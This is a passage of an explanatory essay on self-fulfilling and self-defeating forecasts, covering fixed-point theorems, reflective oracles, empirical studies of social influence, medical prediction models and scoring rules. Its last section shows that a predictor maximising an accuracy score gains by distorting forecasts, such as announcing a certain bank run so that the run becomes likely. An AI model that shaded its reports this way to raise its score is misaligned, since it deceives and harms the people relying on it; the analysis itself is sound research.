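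An editor who knows f can use this to find a self-consistent answer. In the bank-run example, f(0) is 0.081, which is above the diagonal, and f(0.5) is 0.476, which is below it, so the graph crosses the diagonal between 0 and 0.5. At the midpoint, f(0.25) is about 0.199, which is also below the diagonal, so the graph crosses between 0 and 0.25. Repeatedly halving the range in this way converges to 0.1. If the editor starts with the range from 0.5 to 0.8, the same method finds 0.6, which repeated correction cannot reach.

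The picture also shows why the bank has an odd number of self-consistent answers. A graph that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must meet the diagonal an odd number of times, unless it touches the diagonal somewhere without crossing.

Brouwer's theorem extends the argument to forecasts with many outcomes. Suppose the oracle gives probabilities for three outcomes: no run, a run that the bank survives, and a run that destroys it. The probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot each possible forecast as a point in a triangle. The reaction map takes each point to a point in the same triangle. Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a set to itself always has a fixed point if the set is bounded, includes its own edges, and contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle meets all three conditions.

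Without these requirements, there may be no correct answer. If the price of wheat always ended up a dollar above the published forecast, with no upper limit, no forecast would be correct. Similarly, if f(p) = (1 + p)/2, the event is always more likely than forecast unless the forecast is 1, so an oracle that may print any probability except 1 has no correct answer.

The theorem also does not cover every kind of public forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy in this model is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

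### Reactions that jump

Continuity is the condition most likely to fail in practice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A forecaster announces the probability of many infections. The government orders social distancing exactly when this probability is above one half. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always happen.

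| Announced probability of many infections | Government's response | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | No distancing | 1 |
| More than 0.5 | Distancing | 0 |

No announcement is correct when f(p) is 1 for p up to 0.5 and 0 above that, because the graph of f jumps over the diagonal, where f(p) = p. If f(p) = 1 − p instead, the reaction is gradual and an announcement of 0.5 is correct. In the Covid example, Boeken and colleagues recover a correct forecast by giving separate forecasts with and without distancing.

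If the government's response were continuous, a self-consistent answer would exist again, but it might not be useful. Suppose the probability of many infections falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The self-consistent answer is then 0.5. But printing 0.501 would lower the probability to 0.45, and printing 0.51 would lower it to 0. A forecaster would need to know the government's reaction very precisely to give an accurate forecast.

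The physicist John Barrow raised a related objection to Simon's argument in a letter to a newspaper. He wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices" (Barrow, *In short*, 1998). This is a fair objection to claims that a forecast can be exactly right, but it matters less for large groups. Suppose 1,000 voters each abandon a candidate once the forecast passes some personal cut-off, and no two cut-offs are the same. The candidate's share then falls in steps of 0.1 percentage points. There may be no exactly correct forecast, but one will be within 0.1 points of the result.

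The problem is worse when one decision-maker uses a strict cutoff. The school that pays for tutoring when the forecast is below 0.7 changes a pupil's chances by 0.2 at that point, so the best possible forecast misses by 0.1. In the Covid example it misses by 0.5. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. That seems right, since whether f jumps depends on how people and institutions behave.

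An oracle's uncertainty can also smooth out a jump. Suppose an oracle thinks the government's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. By the oracle's estimate, the probability of many infections falls gradually as the announced probability rises over that range, and 0.5 is self-consistent. But an official who knows that the cut-off is exactly 0.5 also knows that many infections will follow an announcement of 0.5.

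### When there is only one answer

Suppose a change of d in the forecast changes f, the probability of the event, by at most L × d, for some Lipschitz constant L below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point. There cannot be two, because if 0.1 and 0.9 were both fixed points, moving the forecast by 0.8 would also move f by 0.8, more than the limit of L × 0.8.

Repeated correction converges to this fixed point from any first draft, however far away. For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, L is 0.5. A first draft of 0 is corrected to 0.2, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and each correction halves the distance to the fixed point at 0.4. Similar conditions appear in results on whether repeatedly retraining a model converges.

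The bank-run example fails Banach's condition because the slope of f reaches about 1.24. But it would meet the condition if depositors were less likely to see the forecast. Suppose there is an even chance that they miss the newspaper, in which case the probability of a run is the baseline, b. The probability of a run once the newspaper prints p is now 0.5b + 0.5f(p), which has a slope of at most about 0.62. Each baseline then has only one self-consistent answer, which is 0.1 if b is 0.1, about 0.25 if b is 0.3, and 0.9 if b is 0.9.

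The number of self-consistent answers depends on the direction of the reaction as well as its strength. If raising the forecast never makes the event more likely, there is at most one, because a graph of probability against forecast that never rises can meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, only once. If raising the forecast never makes the event less likely, Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one, even if the graph jumps, but there may be several.

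Palacio-Vera similarly divides people into "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers," who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In a model where people revise their expectations after mistakes, Palacio-Vera finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecaster.

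Belief is also a problem for Grunberg and Modigliani's original argument. Palacio-Vera points out that their forecaster has to know the whole reaction to a forecast, including how far people will believe it, to find the correct one. In the wheat example, if half the farmers ignore the forecast and expect last year's $6, the average expectation is halfway between $6 and the forecast, and the correct forecast is about $8.86. An economist who wrongly assumes that all the farmers will believe the forecast publishes $8, and the price turns out to be $9.50. So a correct public forecast can exist even when nobody knows enough to find it.

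### Random answers

Randomness can sometimes restore an answer where a reaction jumps. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops this idea for programs that need to predict one another. Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, they simulate each other forever. If both could predict perfectly, whichever was going to lose would change its choice.

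A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that such programs can consult, not an AI system. A program can query it on whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is above p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

This rule handles a program that behaves like the liar sentence. The program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rule allows either answer.

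Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow this rule for every such question at once. They use an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Kakutani's theorem generalises Brouwer's to maps that can take a range of values at a single point. In the picture of the square, that range is a vertical line that joins the two ends of a jump and crosses the diagonal.

Suppose the government in the Covid example asks a reflective oracle whether the probability of many infections is above 0.5, and orders distancing if the answer is yes. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the probability of many infections is 0.5. This works partly because the oracle answers each question independently. A journalist who asks the same question gets a separate random answer and learns nothing about what the government heard, so for the journalist the probability is still 0.5. But if a newspaper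 prints one answer for everyone and that answer is yes, its readers know that the government will order distancing and that there will not be many infections.

A printed probability also reveals more than a reflective oracle does. A program can narrow down a probability by asking the oracle about different values of p, but the random answers prevent the program from ever determining the probability exactly (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*). The program therefore cannot contradict the probability by applying a sharp rule to its exact value, as a government that reads 0.5 in a newspaper can.

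Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies for players who learn about one another. The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about which strategies the others use. They show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, extending a 2016 result to questions with more than two possible outputs. An ordinary program can therefore produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probabilities, but it may never be able to tell how close it has come, so the estimates are little help to someone who needs an answer by a deadline.

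*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. These agents can form consistent predictions of one another. This consistency differs from f(p) = p because the agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, whereas the reaction map takes an announcement as set from outside.

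Reflective oracles don't solve the selection problem either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs which use such an oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. If two depositors each want to withdraw their money only if the other does, both leave it in the bank under one reflective oracle and both withdraw it under another.

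### Learning to make correct forecasts

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that correct forecasts exist, but not how to find them efficiently. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing the reaction in advance, even if the reaction is discontinuous. The proof uses a weaker standard of correctness than f(p) = p.

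Perdomo's standard is a version of multicalibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes on average over many cases. The simplest test is whether the average forecast equals the average outcome. Stricter tests give different weights to different cases. One such test is whether about 30% of small-school pupils with forecasts near 0.3 graduate. A predictor meets the standard if its weighted average error is close to zero on every test in a chosen collection.

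The learning method relies on algorithms built for a harder situation, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of them, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It computes this total for each forecast it might make. If outcomes have tended to be above forecasts even for forecasts near 1, it predicts 1. If they have tended to be below forecasts even for forecasts near 0, it predicts 0. Otherwise the total changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm makes the forecast for which it is zero. Like the argument about crossing the diagonal, this requires a curve without jumps, but here the curve is the algorithm's total rather than the public's response.

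After many rounds, Perdomo's final predictor picks one of the earlier rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round. The algorithm works even against an opponent who is trying to make it fail, so it also works when people are merely reacting to its forecasts.

The theorem requires outcomes to lie within a fixed range. It allows forecasts to affect outcomes, but not the information the predictor starts from, such as a pupil's past grades. The learner also has to try out forecasts on real cases and observe the outcomes. With 100 tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees, with 95% probability, errors of at most about 0.02 after a million cases, but only about 0.21 after 10,000. A large school system might eventually supply a million cases, but there are far fewer banks, and each trial forecast could start a bank run.

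The Covid example shows how this standard differs from self-consistency. Suppose 1,000 regional governments follow the same rule. A forecaster announces 0.499 in half of the regions and 0.501 in the other half. The first 500 regions do not order distancing and have many infections, while the other 500 order it and have few. The average forecast, 0.5, matches the share of regions where infections are widespread. The forecasts pass any test whose weights change only slightly between 0.499 and 0.501. But every forecast is wrong by about 0.5, and a resident who knows the rule can predict the outcome by checking which of the two numbers was announced.

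### Correct forecasts and good outcomes

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists. It gives no reason to prefer one correct forecast over another, such as 0.1 over 0.9 in the bank example.

The existence of a correct forecast also gives a forecaster no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues show that the usual proper scoring rules do not in general reward correct forecasts once those forecasts affect the outcome. In an example from Perdomo's paper, the probability of an event is always 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower otherwise. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number can meet Perdomo's standard. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst that any predictor could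 do. A predictor that always announces 0 is slightly wrong every time, because the event still happens in 1% of cases. But its average squared error is only 0.01, so a forecaster who is paid for low squared error would do better to announce 0 and make the event rare.

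## How strongly announced predictions move outcomes

Whether a question has one self-consistent answer or several depends largely on how steep f is. It can have more than one only if the graph of f drops below the diagonal and then climbs back to it, which requires either a stretch with slope greater than 1 or an upward jump.

Few researchers have measured f itself. Most of the evidence comes from studies of similar effects, such as how well pupils do after teachers hear that their pupils are promising, or which songs people download after seeing a chart.

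### Expectations in the classroom

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published an experiment they had run at an American primary school. They gave the pupils a disguised IQ test, then told the teachers that about a fifth of them were likely to "spurt" that year. They had picked these pupils at random, so any later difference had to come from the label or from chance. Over the year the labelled pupils gained about four IQ points more than their classmates, mostly because of large gains in the two youngest grades.

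The teachers gave no numerical forecasts, so the experiment doesn't yield a slope directly. But the slope was probably below 1, because it would reach 1 only if the teachers had expected an extra gain of just four points, which is modest for a spurt. This argument is weaker in the youngest grades, where the gains were larger.

The result has also been hard to replicate. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal soon tried again at a school in another part of the country and found no effect. Only slightly more than a third of all replications found a significant effect, though this is still well above the one in twenty or so expected by chance if expectations did nothing.

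Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of this research and concluded that the effects are real but typically small, and that they may be more likely to fade than to build up from year to year. However, expectations may have powerful effects on pupils from stigmatised groups, so the slope could be steep for some pupils even if the average is small. Jussim and Harber also thought that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. A strong correlation between forecasts and outcomes is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts affected the outcomes.

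### Music charts and other people's choices

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested false announcements on a larger scale in 2008. About 12,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Others saw no counts, and their downloads measured each song's appeal. In two trials, the researchers reversed the counts after a start-up period, so that the most popular song showed the download count of the least popular one, the second showed the count of the 47th, and so on.

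Salganik and Watts concluded that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs recovered. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and emphasised the recovery. In each of 20 pairs where the inversion had given the less appealing song the higher count, the better song then won a larger share of downloads than the chart showed, so the false advantage shrank. Among the second half of visitors, the song that had fallen from first place to last beat the song that had replaced it by 75 downloads to 74 in one trial and by 99 to 58 in the other.

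Both conclusions can be right. The false counts raised downloads of the weaker songs, so the slope was above zero. But the increase was too small to sustain the false ranking, so f was below the diagonal.

Van de Rijt made the same comparison for several other experiments, plotting the share of earlier people who had supposedly chosen an option against the share of participants who then chose it. This plot is a reaction map, though van de Rijt doesn't call it that. The table gives two points from each of four experiments and the slope between them.

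| What participants did | Lower share shown, and share who followed | Higher share shown, and share who followed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the length of lines, after hearing wrong answers | 87.5%, 9% | 100%, 37% | 2.2 |
| Guessed which of two urns a ball came from | 64%, 57% | 90%, 77% | 0.8 |
| Donated to crowdfunding projects | 80%, 66% | 100%, 89% | 1.2 |
| Rated product reviews | 80%, 48% | 100%, 54% | 0.3 |

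Two of these slopes are above 1, though each is a rough estimate from two points. A slope that steep makes several self-consistent answers possible but doesn't guarantee them. The first row, from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, is an example. When everyone else in the room gave the same obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with it 37% of the time, compared with 9% when one other person gave the right answer. The map is therefore steep near unanimity, but even at 100% it is far below the diagonal, so there is no second fixed point.

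None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the choices would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people online. They made up to seven choices, including one between two candidates in an imaginary election. When participants saw no information about other people's choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. In the main condition, a display at first falsely showed that about 93% of earlier participants had chosen that option, and about half of the first hundred participants chose it. The display added each new choice to its totals, so the false lead shrank, and the other option ended with a majority in all seven cases. If the choices were settling at around 40%, the average slope between 40% and 93% was about 0.2.

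These results are hard to apply to a bank run, for three reasons. First, withdrawals make the remaining deposits less safe, whereas downloads don't change how a song sounds. Van de Rijt names bank runs as a case where a bad outcome could sustain itself for this reason. Second, people could judge the songs for themselves, but few depositors can inspect a bank's loans. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed an earlier experiment on the same website and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Third, the charts corrected themselves over hundreds of choices, while a newspaper that prints a forecast on Thursday may not be able to publish another before a run on Friday.

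The direction of an announcement can matter as well, so people's reaction to good news may not predict their reaction to bad news. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave false votes to some of more than 100,000 comments on a website. False up-votes attracted more up-votes, while false down-votes attracted both more down-votes and enough up-votes to cancel them.

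### Small reactions with large effects

The experiments above measure how many people change their behaviour. An oracle often forecasts an event that happens only if enough people change theirs, and the probability of that event can be much more sensitive to the forecast than any individual's behaviour is.

Suppose a newspaper prints the probability that a bank will fail. If it prints 0, 5% of depositors withdraw their money, and each 0.1 added to the forecast raises that share by one percentage point, up to 15% at a forecast of 1. The bank fails if withdrawals exceed its cash, which is equally likely to cover any share of depositors from 8% to 12%.

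| Printed chance of failure | Share who withdraw | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 9% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 11% | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 1 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 |

Depositors react to the forecast with a slope of only 0.1, which is weaker than any effect in the table of experiments. But the slope of f is 2.5 between 0.3 and 0.7, and there are three self-consistent answers: 0, 0.5 and 1. Announcing 1 instead of 0 changes the behaviour of only one depositor in ten, but it determines whether the bank survives. Small effects in classrooms and music charts therefore don't guarantee that a forecast of a bank run has only one self-consistent answer.

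### Elections and option prices

Elections also have a threshold, but there people may react in the opposite way. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result than projections of vote share did. In a game where voting cost money, participants were also less likely to vote when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning.

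If a confident forecast keeps some of the leader's supporters at home, it reduces the leader's chances. Suppose a candidate's expected vote share is 53%, with a standard error of three points, which gives a 0.84 chance of winning. If publishing 0.84 lowers the expected share by half a point, the chance falls to about 0.80. With a reaction like this, f slopes gently downwards, so there is at most one self-consistent forecast, and it lies slightly below the private one.

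A game with small stakes is weak evidence about real elections. Westwood and colleagues also found that Americans who had expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted, but they may differ from other Americans in many ways besides the forecasts they saw.

The best-known financial case concerns a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist, published the formula in 1973, and an options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. Traders there bought sheets of prices calculated from the formula and used them to find underpriced and overpriced options. Their trades pushed market prices towards the printed ones. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in a 2003 study that the formula had helped to make itself true. De Unánue and Sobrino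 (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, call the 2003 study the canonical demonstration of such an effect.

MacKenzie later distinguished three claims. People may use a model, using it may change what they do, and that change may make the world more like the model. Only the third, which MacKenzie called Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

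It is hard to tell how much of the formula's success was Barnesian. Trading also became cheaper and easier over the same years, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions independently of the sheets. After the crash of October 1987, options that protect against a steep fall became more expensive than the formula allows, and they have largely stayed that way. So the formula's popularity was not enough to keep prices in line with it after a strong enough shock. To find the slope, one would need to know what prices would have done if the sheets had contained different numbers, and there was no second Chicago exchange with different sheets to compare.

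### Medical forecasts that cause the harm they predict

In hospitals, a forecast can change a patient's outcome by influencing just one reader, the doctor who decides on treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a forecast can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients with the best prospects, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,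 so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

The example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, but raises the survival rate of the others from 20% to 40%.

| | Before the model: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
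| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy score (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common score for medical models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When the model makes only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of those who died who had the worse one. Before the change, these shares are 60 out of 100 and 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the model's AUC rises to 0.71 even though twenty more patients have died.

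The AUC measures only whether the model ranks patients correctly. Comparing its probabilities with the outcomes would reveal a problem, because the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 0.4 chance of survival and only 0.2 of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed no outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where it made no difference.

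Retraining would remove this warning sign. A model trained on the new patients would forecast a survival probability of 0.2 for fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% of the patients would survive. For this group, f(p) is 0.4 if the forecast p is above the hospital's cut-off for treatment and 0.2 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.5, the only fixed point is 0.2, but with a cut-off of 0.3, both 0.2 and 0.4 are fixed points. In the second case, a hospital that started with a forecast of 0.4 would keep treating these patients and find the forecast correct. A hospital that started with 0.2 would withhold treatment and also find its forecast correct, but half as many patients would survive.

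Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They used simulations rather than patient records, and in some simulations a harmful model's AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

Accuracy can also make a useful model look bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. A high-risk forecast prompts extra care after discharge, which may prevent the return. Each return prevented makes the forecasts look less accurate, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it.

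*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real patients. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from unconscious patients whom they expect not to recover. The patient then dies, and the death appears to confirm the forecast. Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 patients at one American centre who had died either after such decisions or from causes such as organ failure, where doctors might have held back some treatment. For each patient, three or four experts estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued.

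In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. In 14% of cases at least one expert put it at 10% or more. Most of the estimates were below 1%, so many of the original forecasts were probably right. The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates, but the estimates suggest that some patients had two self-consistent forecasts. If doctors withdraw support whenever they put the chance of recovery below 1%, a forecast of zero comes true because support is withdrawn. For a patient with a real chance of 5%, a forecast of 5% would also have been correct.

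### Why reaction maps are hard to measure

When a newspaper prints a 0.9 probability of a run on a bank, readers see what happens after that prediction but not what would have happened if it had printed 0.1. Comparing banks that received different predictions doesn't solve this, because the facts that lead an oracle to give a high probability also make a run more likely. Boeken and colleagues allow for such shared causes in an extension of their model.

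The earlier example of sound and weak banks shows how large the error can be. Half the banks are weak, and the oracle prints 0.9 for those and, let us now suppose, 0.1 for the sound ones. The chances of a run are:

| | If the newspaper prints 0.1 | If it prints 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound bank | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weak bank | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.725 |

An observer sees only two kinds of case: sound banks with a forecast of 0.1, where runs happen 5% of the time, and weak banks with a forecast of 0.9, where they happen 95% of the time. The slope seems to be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which is steep enough to allow several self-consistent answers. The true slope for a bank chosen at random is 0.375 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.47. The observer estimates the forecast's effect at more than twice its true size because the estimate includes the effect of the hidden losses.

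Printing numbers at random would remove this bias, as random labelling of pupils did for Rosenthal and Jacobson. But few people would accept such an experiment on banks, and it would need a great many of them. In the newspaper's bank-run formula, f(0.7) is 0.718. An editor who wants to know whether there is a self-consistent answer above 0.7 needs to establish that f(0.7) is larger than 0.7. To do this with reasonable confidence, the newspaper would have to print 0.7 for roughly 2,500 similar banks and count the runs.

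Checking one answer is easier than comparing several. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that testing whether a model is performatively stable requires only the data that its own use produces, but finding the best model generally requires exploring the whole map from models to the data they produce. A newspaper that has printed a prediction of 0.9 for many similar banks can learn that 0.9 is self-consistent without discovering that 0.1 would have been too.

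The map also changes with readers' trust. Depositors who know that a newspaper prints some of its numbers at random will take all of them less seriously, so the experiment would underestimate their reaction to honest forecasts. Trust in AI forecasts may also rise as their record improves, which would make old measurements too low. AI-written text can already change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But that AI was trying to persuade people, and a printed probability contains no argument. Its influence depends on how much readers believe it and what they expect other readers to do.

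## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will say

In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy studied how to pay forecasters so that they report honest probabilities. He explicitly assumed that a forecaster could not influence the event being forecast, and Boeken and colleagues point out that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same. Oesterheld and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked which forecast earns the highest expected score when it also affects the outcome.

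Their predictor knows the reaction map f and chooses the announcement p that maximises its expected score after people react. Machine-learning researchers call this announcement performatively optimal. The people who set the scoring rule do not know f. The results show what an accuracy score rewards, but they do not establish whether training would produce such a predictor.

### Two ways to gain points

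Oesterheld and colleagues double the quadratic score described earlier and subtract 1, which makes no difference to which forecast scores best. If an event has probability q once the oracle has announced p, the expected score is

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The penalty for uncertainty is again 2q(1 − q), and the penalty for inaccuracy is 2(p − q)². An oracle whose forecast changes q may lower its total penalty by giving a somewhat inaccurate forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

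Suppose the chance of a run on some bank is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6), which simplifies to 0.42 + 0.3p. The only self-consistent answer is 0.6. Putting 0.42 + 0.3p in place of q and multiplying out gives an expected score of

0.16 + 1.08p − 0.8p².

The best forecast is 0.675, where the slope of this expression, 1.08 − 1.6p, is zero. That forecast makes the chance of a run 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.675 = 0.6225, so the oracle overstates the chance by 0.0525.

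| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Uncertainty penalty | Inaccuracy penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.4902 | 0.0098 | 0.5000 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4800 | 0 | 0.5200 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.4700 | 0.0055 | 0.5245 |
| 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.4580 | 0.0220 | 0.5200 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.4278 | 0.0882 | 0.4840 |

Exaggerating can improve a predictor's score because a small move away from the honest forecast barely increases the inaccuracy penalty. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.61 adds about 0.0001 to that penalty and takes about 0.0012 off the uncertainty penalty. The inaccuracy penalty grows with the square of the error, so it eventually outweighs the gain, but any forecast between 0.6 and 0.75 scores better than the honest one.

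If forecasting a run makes it less likely, for example because the central bank responds with help, the oracle scores better by shading its forecast in the opposite direction. With a slope of −0.3 and the same fixed point, the best forecast is about 0.581, which makes the chance of a run about 0.606. Understating the danger reduces the help the bank receives and makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

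### Why changing the scoring rule does not remove the incentive

Under this version of the quadratic score, a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.68 points if there is a run and 0.28 if there is not. The forecast gives the oracle a stake of 0.4 points in the run, so each increase of 0.01 in the chance of a run raises its expected score by 0.004 points. For a forecast of p, the stake is 4p − 2, which is zero only at 0.5. Below 0.5, the oracle scores higher if there is no run.

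Under every strictly proper scoring rule, nearly every forecast gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is p. For the quadratic score, G(p) is p² + (1 − p)², a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 0.5. Any forecast fixes two payoffs, one for each outcome, so its expected score plotted against the true probability is a straight line. The slope of that line is the difference between the two payoffs, which is the forecaster's stake. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for a forecast p touches the curve G at p and lies below it everywhere else, because otherwise some dishonest forecast would do at least as well as the honest one. G must therefore curve upwards throughout, so the slope is zero for at most one forecast.

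Write g(p) for the stake and g′(p) for the rate at which it changes with p. For smooth f and G, setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction map. For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the error is the slope of f times the distance of the forecast from 0.5. In the example above, this is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525.

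By this formula, a best forecast between 0 and 1 is exactly right only if f is flat there or the stake is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a smooth reaction map drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, the probability that either condition holds is zero. Those distributions give no weight to constant maps, which are the maps of grounded questions. A constant map is flat everywhere, so an oracle asked a grounded question still scores best by being honest. How common honest forecasts are in practice therefore depends on how many of the questions people ask an oracle have nearly constant maps.

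A further theorem covers the case where exactly one self-consistent answer exists. For any strictly proper rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a reaction map whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which some other announcement scores higher. The proof starts with f(p) = p, so that every announced probability is exactly right. Since G is curved, some announcements then score higher than others. With the quadratic score, announcing 1 scores 1 and announcing 0.6 scores 0.52. The next step is to weaken the reaction slightly, for example to f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, which leaves 0.6 as the only fixed point. Announcing 1 now makes the probability 0.96 and scores 0.92, still far more than the 0.52 for announcing 0.6.

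### The best-scoring forecast of the bank run

The newspaper's bank has self-consistent answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table adds the best forecast at each end of the range.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The honest answers 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.82. A forecast of 1, meaning that a run is certain, makes the probability of a run 0.946 and scores 0.892, more than any other forecast, so an oracle that maximises its score prints 1. Anyone who checked its record on many such banks would find runs at about 95% of them, an error of only 5.4 percentage points. If the oracle had printed 0.1, about 90% of the banks would have avoided a run.

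The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models on text, also rewards a forecast that makes a run likely. The oracle's best forecast is about 0.973, which makes the chance of a run about 0.937. It would never print 1, because it would lose infinitely many points if no run followed.

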